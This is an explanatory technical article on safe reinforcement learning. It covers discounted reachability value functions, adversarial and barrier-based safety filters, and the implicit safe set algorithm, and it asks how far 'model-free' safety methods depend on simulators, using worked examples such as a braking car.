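For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.9 · min{10, V}, whose only solution is V = 10. Starting from −3, the updates give −1.7, −0.53 and 0.52, so the car counts as safe after three updates, and its value keeps rising towards 10.

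This works for every system because each update brings any two guesses for V closer together. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, their values for the best next state also differ by at most D, because taking a maximum over the same actions can't widen the gap. Taking the minimum with the same g(s) can't widen it either. The update then multiplies both results by γ and adds (1 − γ) · g(s) to each, so the new guesses differ by at most γD.

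In *A minimum discounted reward Hamilton-Jacobi formulation*, Akametalu and colleagues had already used discounting to get a contraction and pointed out that this allows learning methods to be used for reachability when a system's dynamics are unknown. According to Ganai and colleagues, Fisac's group proved that its own version gives a tighter contraction, so learning can converge faster.

### Where the dynamics model drops out

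The equation for V still contains the dynamics. To find the best action at 50 metres and 20 m/s, the agent has to know where braking, coasting and accelerating would each take the car. Storing a value for each pair of state and action removes this need:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The maximum is now over stored numbers at s′, a state that the agent has actually reached. One recorded step is enough for an update:

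Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) } ]

Suppose the car coasts at 20 m/s for one second, from 50 metres to 30 metres. The stored value for coasting was 12, the best stored value at the new state is −10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The bracket is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (−10) = −4, and the new value is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−4) = 10.4. The agent needs the margin, which here could come from a distance sensor, but it never uses the braking rate or the laws of motion.

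With a continuous action such as braking, a program can't compare every possible action. Many methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output the action with the highest Q. The Q network is called the critic. If the update uses the action chosen by one fixed policy instead of the action with the highest Q, the critic learns how safe that policy is. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* notes that the states from which one policy stays safe are in general only part of the full safe set.

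Fisac and colleagues checked the safety values from Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions. They then used value learning and policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Ganai and colleagues list a lunar lander and the half-cheetah, a jumping two-legged robot, among the test systems. Eighteen variables is three times the practical limit for grids, so nobody can compute the half-cheetah's exact safe set on a grid, and the comparison with known solutions covers only the smaller systems. By 2024, according to the survey, researchers had published results for later methods that learn reachability values on inputs with up to 112 dimensions, mostly readings from laser range sensors.

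### Doomed states that look safe

The added term (1 − γ) · g(s) rewards the agent for being far from failure now, even if failure is certain later. Consider a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to a permanent failure. The margin is −1 in the failure state, 1 one step before it and 2 at every earlier step. The true safety value is −1 along the whole chain because nothing can prevent the failure. With γ = 0.9, the discounted equation gives −1 for the failure state itself, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 one step before it, and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52 two steps before it. Going further back:

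| Steps before failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.52 | −0.27 | −0.04 | +0.16 |

Five steps before certain failure, the value is positive, so a safety filter would let the agent continue. Further back, the value approaches 2, the same as for a state that keeps a margin of 2 forever. Raising the threshold from zero to a small positive number therefore only moves the error further back along the chain.

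The braking car has the same problem. When it is 35 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, it will overshoot the wall by 5 metres even if it brakes fully. With one-second steps and γ = 0.9, full braking already gives this state a discounted value of about +2.

Discounting mixes the current margin with the minimum of current and future margins. The current margin is at least as large as that minimum, so the discounted value is at least as high as the true value in every state. The set it marks as safe therefore contains the whole true safe set, plus some states from which failure is unavoidable. Marking unsafe states as safe is worse than the opposite error, because a filter that is too cautious only reduces performance.

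Raising γ pushes the error further from the failure but makes learning harder:

| γ | Steps before failure at which the chain first looks safe | Updates that guarantee a tenfold smaller error | Possible final error if each update is off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 22 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 41 | 230 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 406 | 2,302 | 10 |

The last column matters most for neural networks, which never fit their targets exactly. Each update passes on a fraction γ of the previous error and adds its own, so small errors can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999, the accumulated error could exceed the difference in value between safe and unsafe states. Training therefore usually starts with a lower γ, so that the values settle quickly, and then raises it towards 1. Each increase changes the solution only a little, so the network starts each stage close to the new solution. The update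 is no longer a contraction at γ = 1, so training has to keep γ below 1.

The number of steps needed depends on how long each step lasts. If a controller acts ten times a second, five steps cover only half a second, but 41 steps cover about four seconds, the time the car needs to brake from 20 m/s to a stop.

### Operators that keep the boundary in place

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discounting in Fisac and colleagues' equation as ad hoc. Two other papers from 2026 look for a contraction that doesn't move the boundary.

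In July, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proposed to discount the margin itself. They multiply the margin at time t by e^(−λt), where λ is a discount rate, before taking the minimum. Like the growing factor that Choi and colleagues used, this shrinking one leaves every sign unchanged, so a path has a negative minimum exactly when it enters the failure set. The shrinking factor also makes the update a contraction. El-Hajj and colleagues work out the theory for reaching a target set and explain that it carries over to avoiding a failure set. In its simplest one-step form, the equation for avoidance is:

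V(s) = min{ g(s), γ · max over a of V(s′) }

For the chain with γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9, −0.81, −0.73, −0.66 and −0.59. The values move towards zero, but every doomed state's value stays negative.

The value function does not distinguish between safe states. Along a path that never fails, the discounted margin is never negative but shrinks towards zero, so its minimum over an infinite future is exactly zero. A car parked 10 metres from the wall and a car parked 100 metres away both have V = 0, so an engineer can no longer require a buffer such as V ≥ 10. A doomed state far from failure is also hard to tell from a safe one. With γ = 0.9, a state 50 steps from certain failure in the chain has a value of about −0.005, which a small error in the network could hide. The boundary is exact in theory, but an approximate learner still needs γ close to 1 to find it. El-Hajj and colleagues also derive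 a finite-horizon version in which safe states can keep positive values, but the network then needs the remaining time as an extra input.

They tested the method on two small systems. The first was a double integrator, a point that the controller can push along a line, which had to reach a target region. Every state can eventually reach that target, so there was no boundary to check, and they compared the learned values with a numerical solution instead. The second was a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to avoid a circular region, and they compared its learned boundary with that of the original, undiscounted problem, computed over a long time horizon. The plots show close agreement in both cases, but the paper doesn't give error figures.

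These experiments used the dynamics at every update. For each sampled state, the program simulated every available control for a tenth of a second and used the best outcome as the training target. Training on the double integrator alone took 200,000 steps with 16,384 states each, or about 3.3 billion sampled states. El-Hajj and colleagues describe the procedure as approximate dynamic programming rather than learning from an unknown environment. In principle, sampled transitions could replace the simulations, as in Q-learning, but they did not test this.

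*Contract2Reach* (November 2026) avoids discounting. It gets a contraction from how it discretizes the original continuous-time equation, and its solution converges to the original value function. If this works at scale, it would preserve both the safety boundary and the graded values on its safe side.

### Reaching a goal while staying safe

An agent that only has to avoid failure can often do so by never moving. In a reach-avoid problem, it must also get to a target set, and it must not enter the failure set on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the discounted equation to such problems. Let ℓ(s) be a target margin that is non-negative exactly inside the target. With the same sign convention for g, the equation is:

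V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ · min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

The inner maximum takes the larger of the value of stopping at the current state and the value of continuing. The minimum with g(s) ensures that reaching the target doesn't make up for a failure on the way. If V(s) is non-negative, the agent can reach the target safely from s. Learning the Q form again requires only recorded transitions.

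The discounting error now goes in the safe direction. If the episode ends early, the agent gets credit only for a target it has already reached, so discounting can lower the value but never raise it. Suppose a safe path leads to the target, with g = 2 everywhere, ℓ = 1 in the target and ℓ = −1 outside it. At γ = 0.9, the values one to seven steps from the target are 0.8, 0.62, 0.46, 0.31, 0.18, 0.06 and −0.04. The agent wrongly rejects the state seven steps away, but it doesn't accept any state from which the task is impossible.

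This also suggests a way to get a cautious safety value. If an engineer knows some states in which the system can stay safe forever, such as parked states for the car, those states can serve as the target. Any state with a non-negative value then has a safe path to one of them. However, the agent will treat some safe states as unsafe, including states where it could stay safe without ever stopping.

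According to Ganai and colleagues, Hsu's group used Deep Q-Network, a standard neural version of Q-learning, on a lunar lander and on a game between two Dubins cars, one attacking and one defending. The largest system had six state variables.

Reach-avoid counts a single visit to the target as success, which isn't enough for an aircraft that has to return to level flight and stay there. The survey describes a 2023 method by So and Fan that gives the agent a budget for its total distance from the target over all time and learns a safety value that depends on both the state and the remaining budget. A second network then finds the smallest budget that the agent can meet safely. So and Fan used the method to keep a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with 17 state variables, from hitting the ground in a low-altitude corridor.

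### Training against an adversary

The methods described so far learn about the disturbances that occur in the data. A robot that nobody pushed from the left during training may have no good response when someone does. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) addresses this by training a second agent to cause failures. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach.

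The critic Q(s, a, w) takes the state, the action and the disturbance w as inputs and learns from the discounted equation. One actor, the controller, chooses actions to raise Q, and a second actor chooses disturbances to lower it. The second actor takes the controller's action as input, which matches the order of max and min in reachability analysis. It also learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to the most harmful response as the controller changes. Oh and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training converges to a local equilibrium, where neither actor can gain from a small change in its policy, though a very different disturbance policy could still defeat the controller.

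They then use the learned values in a safety filter. A control barrier function normally needs the dynamics at every step to predict how fast h will change. Q already includes the effect of the next step, so the filter can use this condition instead:

min over w of Q(s, a, w) ≥ β(V(s))

Here β(V) is a number between 0 and V that sets how much of the safety value the system must keep from one step to the next. If β(V) = 0.9 · V and V is 10, the filter accepts an action only if the value stays at 9 or above under the worst disturbance. Among the acceptable actions, it picks the one closest to the task policy's action. Oh and colleagues prove that with the exact V and Q, the filter always has an acceptable action when the system is in the safe set, and the system never leaves that set. So the filter no longer needs the dynamics to learn the values or to use them.

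Finding the worst disturbance w at every step would be slow, so they train another disturbance network against many controllers, saved at various points in several training runs. The filter uses this network's output as the worst case.

Their smaller experiment is an inverted pendulum, a rod that has to stay within 60 degrees of upright while an outside force pushes it. It has only two state variables, so they could compute the full safe set on a grid. The learned safe set came close to it and was much larger than those of two hand-designed barrier functions. They also started 20 runs near the edge of each method's safe set, with disturbances computed to be as harmful as possible to that method. All three filters kept the pendulum up in every run, so the learned filter's advantage was the larger region in which it allows the system to operate.

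The larger experiment is a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. An adversary could push any point of its body in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons. A trial counted as a failure if any monitored corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials each, the results were:

| Controller | Trials without failure |
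|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 16% |
| Task policy with a switching filter | 38% |
| Task policy with the learned barrier filter | 100% |

The switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, when an error in the learned value leaves no time to recover. It also switched back and forth so frequently that the robot often made little progress. The learned barrier filter intervenes earlier and makes smaller corrections, so an error of the same size does less harm.

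The 100% may overstate the filter's safety. If a filter never fails in 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The adversary in the test was also the same disturbance network that the barrier filter used to predict the worst push, so its predictions matched the pushes it received. An adversary with another strategy might expose weaknesses that this one didn't.

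### Learning from yes-or-no signals

All these methods need a graded margin, but many real systems only report whether something has broken. One option is to learn a yes-or-no label B(s, a), which is 1 if taking action a in state s makes damage unavoidable and 0 otherwise. For deterministic dynamics, this means B(s, a) is 1 if the next state s′ is damaged or if every action available in s′ has the label 1.

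This rule isn't a contraction either, and it has more than one solution, including one that labels every action unsafe. But no solution labels a doomed action safe. An action labelled 0 always leads to an undamaged state with another action labelled 0, so the agent can avoid damage forever by continuing to choose such actions. An exact solution can therefore be too cautious but not too permissive, unlike the discounted safety value.

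To find the largest safe set, the learner can start with 0 everywhere and change a label to 1 only when the rule requires it. Each 1 is correct because it follows from damage the agent has seen. The zeros are provisional until the agent has tried enough actions. In the chain example, the agent would need one failure to label the last step and at least one more update for each step before it.

If the dynamics are random, a probability can replace the label. Ganai and colleagues describe a function φ(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the failure set. It is 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere it is the average of φ over the next states under the best policy. The average of V can be high and positive even when an action has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a state from which failure is unavoidable. If failure is avoidable from the other next states, the average of φ for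 that action is 0.1, which is the actual risk.

Another option is to measure how much choice the agent has left. Define Λ(s) as the share of available actions that lead to a state from which the agent can still avoid failure. This share takes account of the dynamics without any formula for them, because a state with weak brakes or little room has fewer such actions. If the car at 20 m/s can choose any acceleration between −5 and +5 m/s² and hold it for one second, the shares are:

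| Distance to the wall | Actions that keep the car in the safe set |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 91% |
| 60 m | 50% |
| 50 m | 27% |
| 40 m | Only full braking |

The share falls gradually as the car approaches the boundary, so unlike a yes-or-no label, it can warn a learner before the last safe action is gone. The learner can estimate the share by trying actions and updating its estimate for each state as it discovers which next states are dead ends. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an error estimate to each prediction, suits this task well because it lets the learner prefer actions that are very likely to leave it at least one safe action. This reduces failures during learning but doesn't rule them out, because early estimates may still be wrong.

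### What the learner gives up and what it has to see

The convergence proofs assume that each update changes the value of one state, or of all states, exactly as the equation requires. But fitting a neural network to new values in some states also changes its output in others, so the combined procedure may not be a contraction even if the equation is. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether their method converges with a neural network. Oh and colleagues note that their filter can't rely directly on the theory for exact values, and they suggest separate checks after training or during operation.

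Even with an exact table, the learned values are informative only about situations the data cover. Suppose a cautious driver records thousands of trips and never comes closer than 5 metres to an obstacle, so every margin in the data is at least 5. If the table's initial values are also at least 5, no update can produce a lower one. The learned values will then mark everything the driver did as safe, and the data will provide no evidence about anything else. A network might predict smaller margins beyond the data, but the recordings could not confirm where it places the boundary.

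Near misses help, because a graded margin rates stopping 1 metre from the wall as worse than stopping 20 metres away. But they can't show directly that a crash is unavoidable from a particular state. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, for example, every possible action leads to a crash, so any complete recording that passes through this state includes one. A learner that has never seen a crash has to infer the danger from similar states or from another source of knowledge.

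Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, used recordings of real vehicles in extreme manoeuvres to approximate a safety value over a limited time horizon. Their failure set includes both hitting an obstacle and skidding out of control, so a swerve that avoids the obstacle but makes the car skid out of control still counts as a failure. They then trained a driving policy with this value as a safety cost. In simulations and in tests with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the policy reached its goal more often than the baselines and kept larger safety margins.

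The safety value comes from recorded data, but the margin it uses is based on more than data. Jiang and colleagues derived the margin's stability limit from equations for the tyres and the vehicle's motion. Fisac's and Oh's groups trained in simulation, where failures do no harm.

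## What do methods called model-free take from simulators and prior knowledge?

Fisac's and Oh's groups learned safety values without giving the learner any equations of motion, but their simulators contained those equations. An engineer building a robot simulator has to specify the robot's masses, the strength of its motors and the friction of the ground. The learner can then discover the consequences of these facts by trial and error, without breaking anything. Other methods directly assume some fact about the dynamics, such as how hard a car can brake.

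Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, define a simulator as software that implements the dynamics of an environment and in which actions have no real consequences. It allows things that are impossible in the real world, such as resetting to any state or asking for several outcomes from the same state. Together with the assumptions that engineers write in by hand, this gives five ways for knowledge of the world to enter a method called model-free:

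| What the method takes | For the braking car | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a simulator with free crashes | A million simulated drives, many of which end in the wall | How the car responds in every situation the learner tries, including fatal ones |
| Resets to chosen states | Starting again and again from 40 metres at 20 m/s | The same, concentrated on states that a normal drive rarely visits |
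| Answers about actions not taken | Coasting, half braking and full braking, all from the same state | The effect of every action in the current state |
| Constants that bound the dynamics | The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | The worst case, without the details |
| A failure set or safety margin | The car has failed if d is below zero | Which outcomes count as failure, but usually not how to avoid them |

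For safety, the most important thing a simulator provides is crashes that damage nothing, because recordings without failures can't show directly where the boundary of the safe set lies. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to limit the damage when they fall, identified six main causes of falls in hardware experiments and reproduced them in simulation, in combinations of up to three. This produced 81,920 trajectories, each containing attempts to recover and an eventual fall. A real robot falling once a minute, nonstop, would take about eight weeks to produce as many.

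A simulator can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is easy to overlook. A real car at 40 metres can brake or coast, but it can't do one, then go back and try the other. Ordinary Q-learning gets around this by visiting similar states many times and trying different actions. El-Hajj and colleagues' program instead used its simulator to find the outcomes of actions it had not taken.

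A failure set contains little information about the dynamics, but a margin can contain more if it is derived partly from equations of motion, as Jiang and colleagues' is.

### The implicit safe set algorithm

In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) introduced the implicit safe set algorithm, a safety filter for mobile robots that move on a flat surface among round obstacles. They call it model-free because it needs no equations for the dynamics, but it does need a "black-box" function that returns the next state for any state and action. Their examples are a neural network and a digital twin (a high-fidelity simulator of one particular system).

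The algorithm has a design stage and an online stage. In the design stage, an engineer chooses a safety index, which plays the role of a barrier function. If we turn its sign so that positive means safe, the index for a robot heading straight for an obstacle at speed v is:

h = dⁿ − d_minⁿ − σ − k·v

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest permitted distance, σ is a buffer, and n and k are constants to choose. If k is too small, the robot will reach states in which no action keeps h from falling. Zhao and colleagues derive a rule that prevents this. For n = 1, k must be at least v_max/b, where v_max is the highest speed relative to the obstacle and b is the maximum braking rate.

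For a car with a top speed of 30 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², k must be at least 6 seconds. Without the buffers, this gives h = d − 6v, the same cautious time gap as in the discussion of hand-designed barriers. So the rule uses the braking rate, which determines where the true safe set ends, even though it doesn't use the equations of motion. On ice, with braking of 2 m/s², k would have to be 15 seconds, and an engineer who didn't know about the ice would choose the wrong value.

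In the online stage, the filter checks each action the task policy proposes by running the black-box simulator one step ahead. If the current state is safe (h ≥ 0), the next state must be safe too. Suppose the car is 130 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, so h is 10, and the policy proposes to coast for one second. The simulator returns 110 metres at 20 m/s, where h is −10, so the filter rejects the action and searches for the nearest safe one. It tries braking at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 m/s², doubling the step each time, and finds that 3.5 is enough. It then repeatedly halves the interval between 1.5 and 3.5 to find the limit, about 1.54 m/s². Finding the limit to within 0.01 m/s² takes about a dozen queries, nearly all for actions the car never takes.

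When an action has several components, such as acceleration and steering, the filter searches in several random directions and picks the safe action closest to the policy's proposal. If none of these directions leads to one, it tests a grid of actions and makes the grid finer until it finds a safe action.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a robot that starts at a permitted distance with h ≥ 0 keeps both properties forever. Their design rule ensures that every state has at least one safe action, and their search finds a safe action in a finite number of queries. For the proof, they assume that time steps are vanishingly short, that at most one obstacle at a time is close enough to matter, and that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits. They consider these assumptions easy to meet in practice, but the last one is doubtful for a car near its limits,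 because its tyres share their grip between braking and turning and can't do both at full strength.

### Zero violations with a perfect simulator

The experiments used Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach a goal or push a box to it without entering marked areas or touching pillars. The filter corrected the actions of a standard learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization). Across eight tasks with a simple wheeled robot, PPO with the filter had no violations, even during training. All the other safe methods had violations, including two with a cost limit of zero. In one task, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty had 59% more cost per episode than PPO alone.

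The widely quoted figure for reward is 95% ± 9% of the reward of the other safe methods, where 9% is the standard deviation across the eight tasks. The filter reduces reward much more in some tasks than in others. The results for each task in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) imply a range from about 81% for pushing a box past a single hazard to about 107% for reaching a goal past a single pillar.

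Zhao and colleagues ran another test that shows why the speed term in the index matters. They picked a random unsafe state and checked every action. With Safety Gym's default cost, which depends only on distance, no action improved the situation within one step. With the speed term, many did, because braking counts as progress before the distance starts to grow.

The filter achieved zero violations using exact predictions. Safety Gym runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the filter made its queries by running the same simulator forward and then restoring the earlier state. The experiment therefore shows that the method works with a perfect dynamics model, but doesn't test it with an imperfect one. If the real brakes delivered only 80% of what the simulator predicts, the car in the example would end the second with h = −2 instead of 0. The cautious index would prevent a crash in this case,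 since the car would still have far more room than it needs to stop, but the theorem would no longer apply.

The queries also take time. Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on a four-legged robot with 12 joint commands and again found no violations. One search took 0.46 seconds without parallel computing, too slow for a controller that acts ten times a second. In the wheeled-robot tests, simulation used 98% of the filter's computing time. Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the simulator with a faster learned model and accounting for that model's errors.

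### What followed

The 2024 paper extends the theory to time steps of realistic length. In a small test with steps of a hundredth of a second, a filter that treated time as continuous let the robot's index become clearly unsafe, while the corrected version did not. The theorem in the 2022 paper covers only robots that start inside the safe set, although the published abstract claims that the filter also brings robots that start outside it back in finite time. The 2024 paper explains that the original design rule can't guarantee this return, and adds a stronger condition and a procedure that stops the robot from circling an obstacle forever.

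Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, tried to remove the need for a simulator after training. If a filter corrects every dangerous action during training, the policy never experiences the danger and may be unsafe once the filter is gone. Their method, S-3PO, uses the implicit safe set algorithm as the training filter and assigns the policy an "imaginary cost". This is the difference between the safety index that the policy's proposed action would have produced and the index after the filter's correction. In the car example, coasting would have led to h = −10 and the correction leads to h = 0, so the imaginary cost is 10. S-3PO limits the largest imaginary cost in an episode.

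Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy incurs no imaginary cost along a path, it would have followed the same path safely without the filter. The trained policy can then run without the simulator, which they consider too computationally demanding to use during operation. But training needs the simulator at every step, because the imaginary cost depends on what would have happened after an action that was not taken. They also assume that the simulator matches the real dynamics exactly and leave mismatch to later work.

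### A guarantee that needs one constant

*Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) uses no queries about alternative actions. It applies ordinary Q-learning to a system with continuous states, random noise and unknown dynamics, and guarantees a probability of completing a task within T steps. A task can combine conditions logically, such as reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. A small automaton tracks progress and gives the reward.

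The method divides the state space into cells of width at most δ, and the learner observes only which cell the system is in. Q-learning converges if the number of cells is finite and the learning rate is suitable. The remaining task is to bound the error from treating all states in a cell as the same.

Let t(x′ | x, a) be the transition density, which describes how likely each next state x′ is after action a in state x. Let pₖ(x) be the probability of staying in a permitted region A for k more steps. Then:

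pₖ₊₁(x) = ∫ t(x′ | x, a) · pₖ(x′) dx′, with the integral over A

The grid replaces x with a representative point of its cell, at most δ away. H is the Lipschitz constant of the density, so this replacement changes the density at each x′ by at most δH. Since pₖ is at most 1, integrating over A changes the result by at most δHL, where L is the size of A (its length, area or volume). Errors from the remaining steps carry over without growing, because the density integrates to at most 1 over A. Each step therefore adds at most δHL, and after T steps the total error is at most:

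ε = TδHL

For any policy on the grid, the probability of success in the real system differs from the probability of success on the grid by at most ε. The policy Q-learning converges to is at most 2ε worse than the best policy for the real system.

An engineer can choose the acceptable error in advance and work out the cell width from it, but only if H is known. In one example, a heater must keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. The next temperature is roughly 0.978 times the current one, plus heating and random noise with a standard deviation σ of about 0.316 °C. For linear systems like this, Lavaei and colleagues give the formula H = 2m/(σ√(2π)), where m is the multiplier, here 0.978. This gives H ≈ 2.47. The formula already adds up the differences over all next temperatures, so L counts as 1. The results for three cell widths were:

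| Cell width | Learned probability | Best possible on the grid | ε | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 °C | 0.9698 | 0.9753 | 0.2468 | 0.7285 |
| 0.02 °C | 0.9745 | 0.9753 | 0.4936 | 0.4817 |
| 0.05 °C | 0.9543 | 0.9753 | 1.2339 | None |

With cells 0.05 °C wide, ε is above 1, and since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, the bound gives no information. Even at 0.01 °C, the guarantee is far below what the controller seems to achieve. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require cells about 0.0004 °C wide, which means about 5,000 cells for this one variable. A grid that fine over seven variables would have nearly 10²⁶ cells.

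The learner also could not have worked out the guaranteed 0.7285. That number is the best possible value on the grid, 0.9753, minus ε, and Lavaei and colleagues computed the 0.9753 from the exact dynamics to check the method. A learner without the dynamics has only its own estimate, which may still be wrong after a million episodes. With cells of 0.1 °C, the learned probability was 0.9779, slightly above the best possible value of 0.9754.

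The constant H contains a lot of information about the dynamics, since its formula combines the system's response to its current state with the size of the noise. H grows as the noise shrinks, and for a system without noise, such as the braking car, it is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

An upper bound on H is enough, and for a linear system it requires only an upper limit on the multipliers and a lower limit on the noise. An engineer may well know both, and they are much less than a full model. If not, Lavaei and colleagues propose estimating H from recorded trajectories. Their procedure places a smooth bump around each recorded transition, combines the bumps into an estimate of the transition density, and searches for where that estimate changes fastest. But the estimated density is a learned dynamics model, because it gives the probability of any next state. If the data miss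 a region where the dynamics change quickly, the estimate of H will be too low and the guarantee will be false.

The method does satisfy the memory definition of model-free. With 200 cells and 10 heater settings, Q-learning stores 2,000 values for each time step, whereas a full transition table would need 400,000. But the guarantee doesn't extend to larger problems. For a simulated BMW with seven state variables, Lavaei and colleagues switched to DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a neural-network method with no convergence guarantee. It learned to steer around an accident in under 5,000 episodes, but they could not give an error bound.

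### C-STEP

Daubt and Redder (2026) use a simulator to compute the reward in *C-STEP*. Their method builds on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its own future. For a system without noise, they define it as the logarithm of the volume of states that the agent can reach within a time T without colliding. A drone hovering in an open hall can reach a large volume, but one flying fast towards a wall can reach very little, even if the wall is still some distance away. Like the share of safe actions in the previous section, this measure falls while the agent still has safe actions left.

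To estimate the volume, the program samples many control sequences from the current state, simulates each one and records where it ends. It draws a boundary around all the end points and subtracts the regions where the colliding trajectories ended. It then multiplies the task reward by the logarithm of c times this volume, where c is a setting. A smaller c makes the policy more cautious. In the drone experiments, each estimate used 150 one-second trajectories.

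The simulator requires the drone's dynamics, which Daubt and Redder took from a standard file describing the robot's physical properties. Choosing T also requires knowledge of the dynamics. If T is too long, every sampled trajectory may collide, and if it is too short, the measure carries little information. Daubt and Redder suggest setting T to the time the system needs to stop from its maximum speed. For the car, this is 6 seconds from 30 m/s, which depends on the braking rate.

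They tested the drone on 100 randomly varied maps:

| Reward | Successful flights | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 6.56 s |
| C-STEP, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| C-STEP, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| C-STEP, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious drone also spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. A gap of 17 flights in 100 is too large to be luck in the choice of maps, though the gap of 7 for c = 10 could be. Daubt and Redder call the study preliminary. They did not compare C-STEP with other safe methods or test it on a real drone.

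The paper explicitly places its method between pure model-free and model-based learning, because the method needs a simulator to evaluate trajectories. It requires less than many model-based methods do. The simulator only has to report whether a trajectory ended in a collision, not provide derivatives, and nobody has to describe the safe states in advance.

### Digital twins and rough test simulators

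Whether a method's reliance on a simulator matters depends on what the simulator is for. Nan Jiang's 2025 blog post *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* distinguishes a "digital twin" from a "vibe simulator". A digital twin is accurate enough that a policy trained in it can run on the real system. A vibe simulator is a rough stand-in for testing whether a procedure works, from data collection to final evaluation. Engineers then discard the resulting policy and apply the procedure to real data.

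The two roles call for opposite rules. With a digital twin, the learner may use resets, millions of crashes and anything else the software allows, because the twin is meant to get around the real system's limits. A rough test simulator has to reproduce those limits, or the test is misleading. For example, a simulated car shouldn't be allowed to crash during training if the real one can't.

Nan Jiang came to the distinction through a misunderstanding about a wireless network. A collaborator objected that simulating the reflections of radio beams would be a huge project, but the proposal was only for a crude simulator to find errors in the procedure. The same confusion led some researchers to accuse Go-Explore of cheating because the algorithm solved the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge by resetting the game to earlier states. Jiang considers resets legitimate if the research is meant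 for problems with an accurate simulator, but invalid if it is meant for learning in the real world.

The implicit safe set algorithm needs a digital twin because its filter relies on every prediction being correct. In Safety Gym, the same program served as both the environment and the digital twin. For a warehouse robot, someone would first have to build a twin that is accurate near obstacles, where errors matter most.

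Vandergrift and colleagues similarly distinguish solving a simulator for its own sake from using it as a proxy for learning in deployment, where the agent has only one environment and every reward counts. They treat training in simulation for later use on a real robot as a separate case. Their experiments show how results can mislead when researchers mix up these uses.

PQN is a fast version of Q-learning that collects data from many copies of a simulator at once. In one experiment on a small video game, it learned much more slowly with one copy than with 128. With the number of updates held the same, its performance also fell, and it had to collect more steps between updates to recover. A real robot has only one copy of the world, so short training times in parallel simulation are a poor guide to how long the robot would take to learn.

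In another experiment, PPO had to drive an underpowered car up a hill. One version used the simulator to reset to random states for the first two million steps, but not afterwards. It ended up with a better policy than ordinary PPO and kept its advantage without the resets.

They also compared two ways of measuring performance. Most papers periodically pause learning to test the current policy without its random exploratory actions. For two standard algorithms, these tests gave higher and smoother scores than the rewards the agent collected while learning. The gap was modest in their examples, but they expect it to be much larger where a single exploratory action can do lasting damage. A policy may therefore look harmless in tests even though the agent crashed repeatedly while exploring.

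Researchers also usually try many values for an algorithm's settings and keep only the best run. Rainbow, a popular algorithm, has 25 settings. On real hardware, any crashes in the other runs would still have happened. A claim of zero violations during training therefore means little for real-world learning if it covers only the best run.

### Whether the label fits

The main defence of the term "model-free" is that it describes the algorithm and not the source of its data. Vandergrift and colleagues list standard model-free algorithms among those suitable for learning in deployment, and point out that PPO can learn from many simulated copies or from a single robot. They suggest giving the two versions different names, such as PPO-MultiEnv for the one with many copies. Training in a simulator is often also the responsible choice, because the robot can learn about accidents such as falling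 downstairs without having them in the real world.

This defence works better for methods that could still run without a simulator. Fisac and colleagues' safety Q-learning could, but any crashes would happen on the real system. Lavaei and colleagues' method could also run, but it would have no guarantee without a bound on H. C-STEP could no longer compute its rewards, though a trained policy would still fly the drone. The implicit safe set algorithm could not check any actions.

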